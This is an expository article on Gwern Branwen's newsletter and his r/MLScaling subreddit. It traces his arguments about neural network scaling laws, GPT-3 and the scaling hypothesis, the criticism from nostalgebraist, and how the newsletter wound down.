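# Gwern Branwen's newsletter and the r/MLScaling subreddit

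## Gwern, the start of the newsletter, and what scaling means

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an American freelance writer who publishes long essays on his website, Gwern.net. On its home page he lists his subjects as AI, psychology and statistics, and says he is best known for writing about AI scaling, neural networks that produce poetry and anime pictures, darknet markets, Bitcoin, and experiments on himself. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. Scaling means improving a network by making it bigger, giving it more data and using more computation to train it. Branwen argued early that scaling would keep working, and he ran two channels that followed the research. The Gwern.net newsletter was a monthly email of links and site news. He started it in December 2013, and the last issue in its Substack feed went out in June 2021.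 The other channel is r/MLScaling, a subreddit (a topic forum on the site Reddit, run by volunteer moderators), which he opened in October 2020.

In *About Gwern*, Gwern lists the places he has worked for, written for or advised, including *Wired*, the charity evaluator GiveWell, the FBI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The list includes no developer of large models, so he was watching the field from outside the companies that were building it. He has also made more than 90,000 Wikipedia edits since 2004. He prefers a steady stream of small improvements to an occasional big one, and this habit explains why the newsletter exists.

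### How the newsletter began

In February 2013 Gwern asked the users of LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, whether they would subscribe to an email newsletter. Several people had suggested one because he kept no blog, and he began to take the idea seriously at the third or fourth suggestion, which came with an offer to pay (he was short of money). Once a month he would gather the links he had shared on Google+, then Google's social network, along with excerpts from articles, his better forum comments and a digest of changes to his site.

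Someone asked Gwern why he didn't blog instead. He answered that Gwern.net had no natural place for a blog and that he had watched people waste countless hours on blog software. He also thought more people used email than feed readers, the programs that check websites for new items. Email gives every subscriber a durable copy, too. His own email went back to 2004, while Google's feed reader seemed to drop old items at random. And people accept paying for a newsletter, whereas he could hardly imagine anyone paying for a feed. One user objected that he used his feed reader constantly and had come to regard newsletters as close to spam, but a few replies later he had partly convinced himself to use email as an archive.

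The first issue followed ten months later. In *December 2013 News* (2013) Gwern described the mailing list as "a more meaningful and summarized version of the RSS feed". His site had begun on wiki software that published every edit as a feed item. This works well for a wiki where many editors check one another's changes, but poorly for a single author who revises the same long essays for years. The feed might report thirty changed pages on a day when he had only repaired dead links.

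He still kept the feed going alongside the newsletter for more than five years. According to the site's *Changelog*, he dropped it in April 2019, leaving the newsletter as its replacement. Some readers had relied on the feed and found a monthly summary too coarse, and he admitted that he did not always send it on time.

Gwern wrote in the first issue that he was including links "while I was at it", and that he didn't know whether subscribers would want them. The links later made the newsletter a record of machine learning research, since they show what he thought worth reading in a given month. As the audience grew, he changed mailing services twice. According to the *Changelog*, he left MailChimp in March 2018 over its fees, and left its successor, TinyLetter, in May 2020 because the list had reached that service's limit of 5,000 subscribers. Pages in the newsletter's format kept appearing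 on his site after the emails stopped, but some are unfinished. For example, the description line of *February 2025 News* (2025) still contains the placeholder "links on TODO".

### Parameters, data, compute and loss

Much of the scaling research in those links concerned language models, which are neural networks that predict the next token in a text. A token is a whole word or a fragment of one. Two OpenAI models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), come up constantly.

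Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion. A language model's data is the text it trains on, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Compute is the amount of calculation, and training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Two of these go to making the prediction, and roughly four to working out how each parameter should change. For GPT-3 that comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do them.

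Loss measures how badly the model predicts. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, in units called nats. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69, one that gave it a tenth scores 2.30, and one that was certain and right scores zero. Researchers average this over a large body of text kept out of training. An average loss of 2.30 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

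Few-shot learning is a model's ability to do a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt. For instance, the user might write some English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and end with an English sentence on its own. The model continues the pattern by translating that sentence, without any change to its parameters. Before GPT-3, the usual way to get a language model to do a new task was fine-tuning, which means collecting thousands of labelled examples and training the model further on them.

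In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with them. How much the examples help depends on the size of the model. On LAMBADA, a test where the model must supply the last word of a passage, showing examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's from 76.2% to 86.4%. GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to use examples in this way, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

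### The scaling law of January 2020

A few months before GPT-3 appeared, a group made up mostly of OpenAI researchers had measured how loss falls as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and fitted curves to the results. For model size they got

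L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L is the loss in nats per token, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³, which has no deeper meaning because it depends on how the text is cut into tokens. The exponent matters more because it determines how fast the loss falls. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a reduction of about 5%. The same kind of formula held for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that doubling the model or dataset lowers the loss by only a few percent. The regularity surprised people. The depth and width of the network hardly mattered.

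GPT-2 and GPT-3 make a good worked example:

- For GPT-2, N_c / N is 8.8 × 10¹³ divided by 1.5 × 10⁹, or about 58,700. Raised to the power 0.076, that gives a loss of 2.30.
- For GPT-3 the ratio is about 503, and the loss comes out at 1.60.

So a 117-fold increase in size, just under seven doublings, should lower the loss by about 30%. This is equivalent to the model guessing among five equally likely tokens instead of ten.

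The figure of 1.60 is an ideal, because the formula assumes ample data and training that runs until the model stops improving. Kaplan and colleagues also give a rule for how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, or fitting the quirks of its training text. For 175 billion parameters, the rule gives about a trillion tokens, over three times what OpenAI used. GPT-3's actual figure should therefore be somewhat higher than 1.60. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern used GPT-3's compute to estimate it at 1.73.

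In the same passage, however, he wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. He seems to have mixed his units, since the 3.3 is in bits (base-2 logarithms) and the 1.73 appears to be in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats is 2.30, so the fall is about 25%. If anything, the correction helps his case, because the jump in ability that impressed him came from a smaller change in loss than he thought.

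GPT-3 was also a test of the law, since it was more than a hundred times larger than any model in the original measurements. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the trend of loss against compute continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. Researchers had published the curve before these results, which makes the close fit strong evidence for the law.

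Kaplan and colleagues knew the trend could not continue forever. Language is never perfectly predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero. They also noticed that their formulas for compute and data contradict each other at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and they expected the trend to break at or before that point. Their curves have held up better than their advice on how to use extra compute. For every tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model five times larger and only twice the data. The Chinchilla study from Google's lab DeepMind revised that split in 2022.

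### From the law to the hypothesis

The law predicts a model's loss but not which abilities the model will have, because loss is an average over every token in a text and most tokens are easy. Gwern gives an example in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Suppose one model always gets the pronoun right in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", and another guesses between "he" and "she" at random. Any reader would notice the difference at once, but it changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, which would barely show on a graph.

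Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it still had to be investigated whether a lower loss would mean better performance on tasks people care about, and they warned that smooth curves might conceal abrupt changes in what a model can do. They compared this to economic growth, where the total rises steadily without showing which inventions are behind it. GPT-3's results then partly answered the question. Lower loss did bring gains across a broad range of tasks, but the gains were very uneven, in a pattern that nobody could have predicted from the loss. GPT-3 beat the previous record on LAMBADA by 18 percentage points but still did poorly on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and on some sets of reading-comprehension questions.

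The scaling hypothesis is the much bolder claim that scale is enough. In Gwern's strong version, once researchers have a network design that scales well, they can train larger and larger copies, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. He contrasts this with a weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, in which large models are necessary but researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, as if rebuilding a brain one module at a time. A loss formula cannot settle whether the missing abilities will arrive with further scaling or need new ideas, so the two camps can agree on every point of the measured curve and still disagree about this.

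Gwern's argument that better text prediction leads to understanding goes roughly as follows. Early in training, a model learns simple regularities, such as which letters are common, which words exist, and which words tend to appear together. Fixing the errors that remain takes something like understanding, such as remembering that a character died ten sentences ago or knowing that water in a freezer freezes. People predict English text at a loss of around 0.7 bits per character. On this argument, a model that matched them would need whatever abilities people use to do it.

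He did not find this wholly convincing, and wrote that it "feels too much like a magic trick". The argument may hold in the limit and still be useless in practice. Learning the subtle things might take more text than exists or impossibly large models, or a network might use all its capacity to memorise facts. I think this is the right worry, and only building the models could address it. He said he didn't know what a model larger than GPT-3 would actually learn to do, and that he knew of nobody who did.

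Gwern was sceptical of the scaling hypothesis at first. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, the transcript of an August 2024 podcast conversation, he recalls reading the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil in the mid-2000s. They held that enough computing power would bring the right algorithms with it, which struck him as magical thinking. He grew less doubtful over years of watching networks get larger and take on new tasks, and he came to see GPT-3 as the "crucial test", because the paper should have been unimpressive if scaling was bogus. Hindsight may have shaped this account, but he had already admitted in the 2020 essay that he had been wrong and the believers in scaling right. He says the chart of few-shot learning, on the first or second page of the GPT-3 paper, persuaded him.

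## The newsletter in 2019 and 2020 and its issue on GPT-3

A typical issue of the newsletter began with what Gwern had written or changed on his site that month. A long list of links followed, sorted by subject, many with a comment of a line or two in brackets. His reviews of books, films, operas and anime came after that. Some months he had little new work of his own, and in October 2019 he put only "Nothing completed" under the heading for his writings.

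AI was one of the newsletter's many subjects. In *December 2019 News*, Gwern (2019) advertised links on gene editing, the replication crisis (the discovery that many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the studies), computer latency and suffering, but not on AI. Genetics came first among the links, as it had in October, and other issues also covered statistics, politics, psychology, technology, economics and fiction. Gwern's comments could be blunt. When he linked a study of how designers work with data, he asked why so many charts are useless, and answered that many designers don't look at the data because they would rather fiddle with shapes and colours.

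### What the 2019 issues said about machine learning

The October 2019 issue already had the heading "Matters of Scale", from which the subreddit later grew. Under it Gwern listed AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II at grandmaster level, and a robot hand that OpenAI had trained to solve a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI had trained the hand's network in simulation and kept varying the simulated world. Gwern commented that this variety led to "emergent meta-learning", meaning that the network had learned to adapt to new conditions without anyone building in that ability. He made the same point about GPT-3 seven months later.

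In *2019 News*, Gwern wrote that "the theme of 2019 was scaling", citing GPT-2, AlphaStar, the image generator StyleGAN, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games without being given the rules. Researchers had now gone well past the point where critics had long said size and compute would stop helping. He thought the strong connectionist thesis looked more likely to be right every year. On that view, a huge number of simple units, trained for long enough on varied enough tasks, will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Nobody would have to design special modules for reasoning. He mentions GPT-2 but not GPT-3, so he probably wrote the passage before May 2020. He was less optimistic about self-driving cars, which he called "a bitter mystery", and virtual reality, which he expected to take decades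 to catch on.

The annual issue also had a part called "What Progress?", in which Gwern asked why deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, had surprised nearly everyone, himself included. A draft of that part, *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, compares deep learning with the AI of the 1980s. Around 2009 he had read up on Lisp machines, 1980s computers sold for AI work. He thought their software was superb but rolled his eyes at the AI that ran on them. With deep learning, the graphics chips were very hard to program, but the results were uncannily good, especially at perception, where AI had always struggled. No single paper convinced him; he was persuaded by years of reading papers, with an occasional jolt such as AlphaGo. Within about seven months, that DeepMind program took computer Go from the hope of someday beating a professional to a level far beyond any human.

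He attributes the surprise to a trap. While computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers get better results by building human knowledge into a program than by training a general-purpose network. The general method gains the most from scale, so it looks the worst early on. Its poor results attract no funding, and without funding nobody can run the many failed experiments it takes to find the right techniques. Researchers escaped the trap only when a single graphics chip was powerful enough to run experiments and set records. Better ideas alone would have made little difference. Residual networks, a design that later made very deep networks practical, already existed in the 1980s, but nothing came of them.

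One problem with this explanation is that bad methods also perform poorly on small computers, so poor early results don't show whether a method is a neglected breakthrough or a dead end. Gwern saw this problem. He asked which graph he should have believed in the 1990s and couldn't name one. He was still considering the question after GPT-3, when he wrote in a forum comment that deep learning had been easy to predict, roughly to the date, for anyone who accepted one "extreme fringe lunatic theory". He wanted to know whether everyone else had been wrong for good reasons, as the Greeks who rejected a sun-centred universe had been.

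### The issue of May 2020

*May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020) was the first issue sent through Substack, because the mailing list had outgrown TinyLetter. Gwern warned readers that Substack could cut long emails short and recommended the version on his website. The timing was awkward because the issue contained the most important piece he ever put in the newsletter.

The rest of the issue was much as usual. He announced a prototype generator of anime pictures and a dataset of 855,880 cropped anime figures. AI came first among the links this time. Under "Matters of Scale" he linked an OpenAI study which found that training a network to the level of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, now took 44 times less compute. He commented that the first prototype is never the best one, and that researchers "make huge mistakes with the simplest things". Further down,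 the issue included items on the Amish sewing masks for Ohio hospitals, a man who counterfeited $250 million, and the physics of falling toast, as well as a review of a book on China's Cultural Revolution and a good deal of *My Little Pony* fan music.

The issue included a commentary headed "On GPT-3: Meta-Learning, Scaling, Implications, And Deep Theory" between Branwen's own projects and the links. He went into more depth than usual because the announcement seemed to have "sunk almost without a trace". OpenAI had published no blog post, and few researchers showed interest. He later moved the commentary to a separate page, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, and left a pointer in the issue. The page now includes remarks from October and December 2020 and from 2025, so it doesn't show exactly what subscribers read in May.

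### What he concluded from GPT-3

He first argues that a model can keep getting better at prediction only by coming to understand what it reads. He gives rough figures for the stages of this improvement, based on watching small networks that work one character at a time. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict a character. Learning letter frequencies brings this down to about 5, and learning a vocabulary brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 the text sounds human for a few lines.

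Gwern uses addition to explain why a model wouldn't just memorise its training text. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding, so memorising is easier at first. But the internet contains far more sums than any network could store. As training goes on, the memorised list has to grow but the general method doesn't, so the method eventually predicts better for its size. "Neural nets are lazy", as he puts it, and only large and varied data makes them learn more than the easy answers.

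Gwern admits that the results of GPT-3's jump in size surprised him. He had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, and several large models of 2019 and early 2020 had made him think the gains from scale were starting to level off. Instead, they continued as the scaling law predicted. Gwern had written that the connectionist thesis looked more likely every year, but he had still doubted that the next jump would succeed, which makes GPT-3 a better test of his beliefs than if he had been sure.

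GPT-3 was also cheap to train. Branwen put the cost at about $5 million, and the compute was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program. Models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. He mocked researchers who found such sums absurd, pointing to what governments spend on particle physics.

GPT-3's few-shot learning, which Gwern calls meta-learning, mattered most to him because nobody had designed the model to do it. He compared this to other cases where an ability had appeared once the training was large and varied enough, a pattern he calls the "blessings of scale". In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen.

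Branwen argued that if scale had brought new abilities once, larger models should bring more. With a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the loss would fall by another 30% or so, from 1.73 to 1.24. To estimate how much compute it would take to match a person, he assumed that GPT-3's prediction error was twice a human's, and got 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If AI compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had measured, someone would reach that in 2027. He called this extrapolation irresponsible, and he was right to distrust it, because the factor of two comes from very patchy data, including a human score that OpenAI gave without a source.

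Gwern thought hardly anyone but OpenAI would try to build these models. He considered Google Brain, Google's in-house AI group, too practical, and he thought DeepMind expected to need new algorithms. Other Western labs such as Facebook's seemed uninterested to him, and he was unsure about Chinese companies. He thought all of them could afford it but lacked "the courage of their convictions". OpenAI was poorer and couldn't beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so in his view it had little to lose by betting on scale. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, he noted that no other lab had trained a model even as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and was older than GPT-3.

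This was a fair description of 2020 but failed as a forecast, since he also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race. On the same page, he asked whether labs would soon be discussing models 100 times the size, trained on video and images as well as text and used to run agents that plan and write code. In October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes."

He was much harsher on AI experts, who in his view had no model of how progress happens and learned nothing from failed predictions. He challenged anyone who thought AGI nearly impossible in the next few decades to say whether they had predicted in writing what GPT-3 could do. He said nobody had, including himself. He did make one specific prediction, that models would master WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters.

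### Why he wrote it

In his 2024 podcast interview, Gwern Branwen describes becoming convinced of scaling as a "gradual trickle of drops". He followed the blog of Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who extrapolated trends in computing power and expected the first generalist systems around 2019 and AGI by 2030. GPT-2 shook him in 2019 because it could summarise a text on request without being trained to. The draft of "What Progress?" contains much the same account, so he did not invent it after GPT-3 had proved him right.

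After reading the GPT-3 paper, Branwen turned to Twitter and found people saying it showed how badly scaling worked, since the model didn't even set records on many tests. This made him "so angry I had to write all this up". He thinks they had missed the earlier evidence, especially a 2017 paper in which researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found that error kept falling predictably with scale. He thinks they also overrated clever algorithms, as he once had. He partly blames research papers for this, because they present a discovery as the result of insight when it often came from trial and error on a lot of hardware.

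### nostalgebraist's objections

The most careful criticism came from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who worked in language processing, liked GPT-2 and ran a Tumblr bot on it. In late May 2020, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (nostalgebraist, 2020) called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2", since people had already learned from GPT-2 what large models could do. Nostalgebraist also found the few-shot results unimpressive. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, one example in the prompt helped, but adding more made little difference. For arithmetic, OpenAI had put 50 solved problems in the prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could teach a model that the first 49 hadn't. If GPT-3 could already add, it hardly needed examples, and if it was learning to add from the prompt, that would be astonishing and OpenAI should have said so. Nostalgebraist was most interested in an experiment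 that got almost no attention, in which OpenAI gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 managed this six times out of six.

One commenter compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the proverbial pedant of academic peer review. Nostalgebraist later stood by most of the post but retracted the claim that the paper was about the least interesting one imaginable, because a jump that large was worth making whatever the result. More importantly, nostalgebraist admitted to having thought it obvious that nobody would use few-shot prompts for real work, and to being shocked when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3 on that basis.

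In a longer essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) disputed Gwern's argument directly. He accepted that loss would keep falling, that it might fall all the way to the limit, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities, but he disagreed about how fast models would improve. The scaling law matters a great deal if a model needs ten times the compute to become noticeably smarter, but it is true and useless if the model needs 10¹⁰⁰ times. Gwern's only evidence on this point was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist doubted that prompting could show this.

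A mouse in a maze uses whatever abilities it has because it wants the food at the end. A language model, by contrast, is trained to guess how a text continues, and many texts are full of mistakes, so a wrong answer may be a good guess about what a careless writer would say. Prompting makes models look less able than they are. It also exaggerates the benefit of size, because a bigger model is better at guessing which task the user has in mind, and observers mistake this for skill at the task itself. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a few examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller, so either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores suggested or most of its size was wasted.

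In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, Gwern wrote that text from a model can show that it knows something but can't show that it doesn't. GPT-3's arithmetic gave him a good example. The model's tokens split long numbers into uneven chunks, and adding commas made it markedly better at five-digit sums, so its low score had reflected the format of the question. After a week of his own experiments, he reported in *GPT 3* that the model could write parodies of a kind he had never seen from GPT-2, and he listed common mistakes in prompting it.

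The two agreed that a failed prompt proves little. But under Gwern's rule, successes count as evidence for scaling while failures never count against it, so the rule can't be used to answer the objection that bigger models are partly just better at reading prompts. A fairer test is to fine-tune small and large models on the same task and compare them. By November 2021 nostalgebraist had added a note about a paper from that March that did something close to this. In the paper, GPT models matched BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE when the prompt was tuned automatically. This suggests that earlier prompts hadn't brought out all of the models' ability, but the paper didn't test any model as large as GPT-3.

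nostalgebraist had predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other skills, and wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. Later language models contradicted the prediction about reasoning by solving research problems in mathematics. Besides lowering the loss, their developers trained them on problems with checkable answers and rewarded the correct ones, which is much closer to putting food at the end of the maze. So Gwern was right about where large networks were heading, but the narrower claim that better text prediction is enough by itself is less certain.

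Many people first learned of this dispute from Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the widely read blog Slate Star Codex. He published "The Obligatory GPT-3 Post" on 10 June 2020, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) released a 26-minute reading of it two days later. Alexander said he was no expert and was summarizing questions that others had raised, "especially comments by gwern and nostalgebraist", both of whom he broadly trusted on AI. His readers thus encountered the scaling hypothesis as one side of an argument between two well-informed people, about two weeks after the GPT-3 paper came out. At the end of the year, Gwern listed the GPT-3 commentary first among his writings in *2020 News*.

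## The subreddit opens and the newsletter stops, 2020 to 2022

Gwern opened r/MLScaling in October 2020. He mentioned it in that month's *Changelog* near the end of a long list of small changes to his website, after repairs to dark mode, hyphenation and margin notes. He explained briefly that the subreddit would be a more convenient way to browse the "Matters of Scale" links. On Reddit, readers can argue about each paper on its own page, which they can't do in a monthly email.

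In *ML Scaling Subreddit*, the description on his website, Branwen asks for research involving "big numbers", such as billions of parameters or millions of training examples, and gives GPT-3 as the example. Most AI research happens at a much smaller scale. He compares the kind he wants for the subreddit to high-energy physics, where an experiment can need specialised methods, a large investment and a consortium. His list of topics includes how such models work, who builds them, who will pay and what the consequences will be for the world.

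Gwern announced the subreddit on LessWrong on 30 October 2020. The announcement drew little attention, and is listed with 21 points and no comments in *Scaling Laws*, the forum's index of posts on the subject. Neither his site nor the forum has figures for the subreddit's membership or how often people posted. From January 2021, the heading "Matters of Scale" in the emailed newsletter issues linked to the subreddit, so the two ran side by side for a few months.

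### What Gwern picked out

In *October 2020 News* (2020), Gwern linked a study by Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI, who wanted to know whether the scaling law held outside text. They trained the same type of network on images, video, mathematics problems, and images paired with captions. In every case the loss followed a power law plus a constant:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters or the amount of compute, and x₀ and α are constants fitted to each kind of data. L∞ is the loss that scaling cannot remove, because the data are partly random. Scaling can reduce the second term. The January 2020 formula for language is the same, with L∞ set to zero.

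Gwern concluded that GPT-3 was neither a fluke nor specific to language, and advised, "GPT-3 all the things!" The study is good evidence for his conclusion, because the law held for video and mathematics, where it could easily have failed. Henighan and colleagues also trained their image models further to classify pictures. Classification kept improving with model size even as the original loss levelled off near its floor, which supports Gwern's earlier point that a tiny drop in loss can mean a useful gain in ability.

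The April 2021 issue included a study of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Andy Jones trained programs that learned by playing against themselves, over a millionfold range of compute. As Branwen summarised it, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins 66% of the games, or about two for each one it loses. If every doubling of compute doubles those odds, a program with ten times the compute should win about ten games for each loss. This pattern stops once both sides play perfectly. Jones also found that a tenfold increase in training could replace a fifteenfold increase in search during the game. Developers of language models later made a similar trade in the other direction, letting models do more calculation before they answer.

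Hex has an advantage over text as a test of scaling because winning is the goal of the game, whereas a language model's loss is only a stand-in for the abilities people want. Jones was also a single author whose very fast code made the experiments affordable, so research on scaling laws didn't always need a consortium.

Other items covered large models built outside OpenAI. In 2020, Branwen had thought hardly anyone else would try to build them. In the April issue he reported that Naver, a South Korean internet company, had announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean-language model with 204 billion parameters. "Who knew Naver was even trying?" he wrote. Naver had released no test results and hadn't said how much compute it used. The same list included PanGu-α, a Chinese model from Huawei with about 200 billion parameters, trained on Chinese-made hardware and software. He called it a partial replication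 of GPT-3 because Huawei had stopped training after about 43 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, even though the two models were similar in size.

He was impressed by how fast Chinese labs could copy, but not by their originality. In March he had asked readers to name the last three major breakthroughs from purely Chinese labs that could compare with OpenAI's recent work. The newsletter also covered the beginnings of Anthropic, later a rival to OpenAI. In January Branwen listed staff who were leaving OpenAI, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, most of them for an unnamed new organisation. In May he noted Anthropic's launch with $124 million.

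His longest comment on a single paper in the May issue was about MLP-Mixer, an image-recognition network from Google. It used only very simple layers, without the image-specific components of earlier designs. It did worse than its rivals on small datasets, but the gap shrank as the data grew, and it matched them on the largest dataset. Branwen took this as another case of the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods using lots of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He thought that people who complained that Mixer was a few percent worse than a finely tuned competitor were only showing why the research mattered.

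This point has some merit, because a new design has had much less tuning than an established one, but a dead end would look just as bad early on. Mixer did not displace the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 and most other large language models use.

### Jensen Huang's 100 trillion parameters

The April issue also quoted a forecast by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In a keynote that month, he said he expected models with several trillion parameters within a year, and "100 trillion+ parameter models by 2023". A model with 100 trillion parameters would be more than 570 times the size of GPT-3. Nvidia sold the chips needed to train such models, and Branwen quoted the forecast without comment.

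The first part came true quickly. The same issue listed a Chinese model with 1.75 trillion parameters. *Machine Learning Scaling*, a bibliography that Gwern published later that year, includes M6-10T, a 2021 Alibaba model with 10 trillion. Both models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each input, so they took far less compute than dense models of the same size.

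The second part is true only on a technicality. The bibliography also includes Persia, a 2021 system for training recommendation software with up to 100 trillion parameters. Nearly all the parameters in such software are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe each user or product. In the May issue, Branwen had written that embeddings "aren't 'real' parameters" and that a model made of them would never learn to do what GPT-3 could, at any size. No developer announced a language model anywhere near 100 trillion parameters by the end of 2023. OpenAI kept the size of GPT-4 secret, but unofficial reports put it below two trillion. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study had given developers good reason to use extra compute to train on more data instead of only adding parameters. Huang was right that spending on training would keep rising steeply, but wrong to expect parameter counts to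 keep growing at the same pace.

### How the newsletter ended

The last emailed issue, for May 2021, went out on 11 June 2021. It contains no farewell, and Branwen opened it by mentioning that he would be in Denver that weekend for a conference. The April issue had gone out eight days earlier, about a month late. As of May 2026, the Substack feed had nothing newer than the May 2021 issue.

Gwern kept making monthly pages on his site. The one for January 2022 has a full set of links, and the *‘newsletter/2022’ directory*, the *‘newsletter/2023’ directory* and the *‘newsletter/2024’ directory* list a page for every month. Some are unfinished, as is the February 2025 page. *January 2023 News* (2023) has four AI papers and a fair number of other links, but nothing under the headings for politics, books and films.

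Neither the last issue nor the *Changelog* gives a reason for the end of the emails. In late 2025 the *Changelog* still described the monthly mailing in the present tense. In *Towards Better RSS Feeds*, an essay about how to notify readers of changes to his site, Gwern argues that writers with several outlets can keep them all up for a while, until an interruption creates a backlog they never clear and they settle for one. The late April issue and the half-empty pages would fit this, but he doesn't apply the argument to the newsletter.

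### The bibliography, and what a chosen list can prove

Gwern posted the scaling bibliography, *Machine Learning Scaling*, on LessWrong on 23 October 2021. He was responding to renewed discussion of work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who had argued that deep learning's demand for computing power was becoming unsustainable. Gwern thought the people discussing it didn't know what real research on scaling laws looked like. He still recommended the subreddit, but it kept growing, and he wanted something shorter and better organised to point people to. The bibliography groups papers by subject, including the GPT models, reinforcement learning and theory, and has a historical section that goes back to 1987.

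Branwen describes the list as papers "showing smooth scaling", so a paper where bigger models failed to improve is less likely to be included. Researchers are also less likely to publish such a result. But the first entry is a 2016 paper on image recognition that he labels a negative result on scaling, with the comment "wrong, but why?"

If separate teams measure steady improvement in speech recognition, translation, image recognition and board games, then the pattern is real in all those fields, however Gwern selected the papers. This refutes the view that scaling happens only with text. But the list doesn't show how often scaling fails, because it would look much the same whether nine attempts in ten had succeeded or only three. It is also weak evidence for the scaling hypothesis, which is about abilities beyond the range anyone had measured.

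In June 2022 a group of researchers announced the Inverse Scaling Prize for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. LessWrong lists the prize pool as $250,000. The organisers gave awards to eleven tasks. Researchers at Google then tried the eleven on models trained with five times as much compute. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks, which remain counterexamples, and on six it fell and then rose again. These results help the case for scaling more than another eleven entries in the bibliography would, because entrants could win money by finding counterexamples.

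The same caution applies to Gwern's record of picking important papers. In *What's the best machine learning newsletter?*, posted in March 2022, Putz (2022) asked Effective Altruism Forum users how they kept up with the field. Gwern named r/MLScaling among his main sources. Another user then said it was hard to imagine a newsletter that could have picked out the 2017 paper introducing the transformer from the hundreds at that year's conference. Gwern replied that his newsletter had included the paper in its June 2017 issue and that he had put it in his list of the year's best. He had left out capsule networks, a much-discussed design from the famous researcher Geoffrey Hinton that came to little. The yearly list is better evidence than the monthly issue, which could contain dozens of papers. Still, Gwern himself chose to recall this success, and nobody in the thread counted his misses.

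### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Although the bibliography is about smooth curves, Branwen was just as interested in abilities that seem to appear all at once. When a reader asked him for graphs of sudden jumps, he said that many of the papers contained them and that the jumps were a critical fact about scaling. He had already linked a theoretical paper in the March 2021 issue and asked whether to expect jumps as networks grow.

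A language model's loss can fall smoothly even when its abilities appear suddenly. On Gwern's account, each skill follows an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off. The model learns a huge number of skills, and because each starts to climb at a different point, the sum of their curves is smooth.

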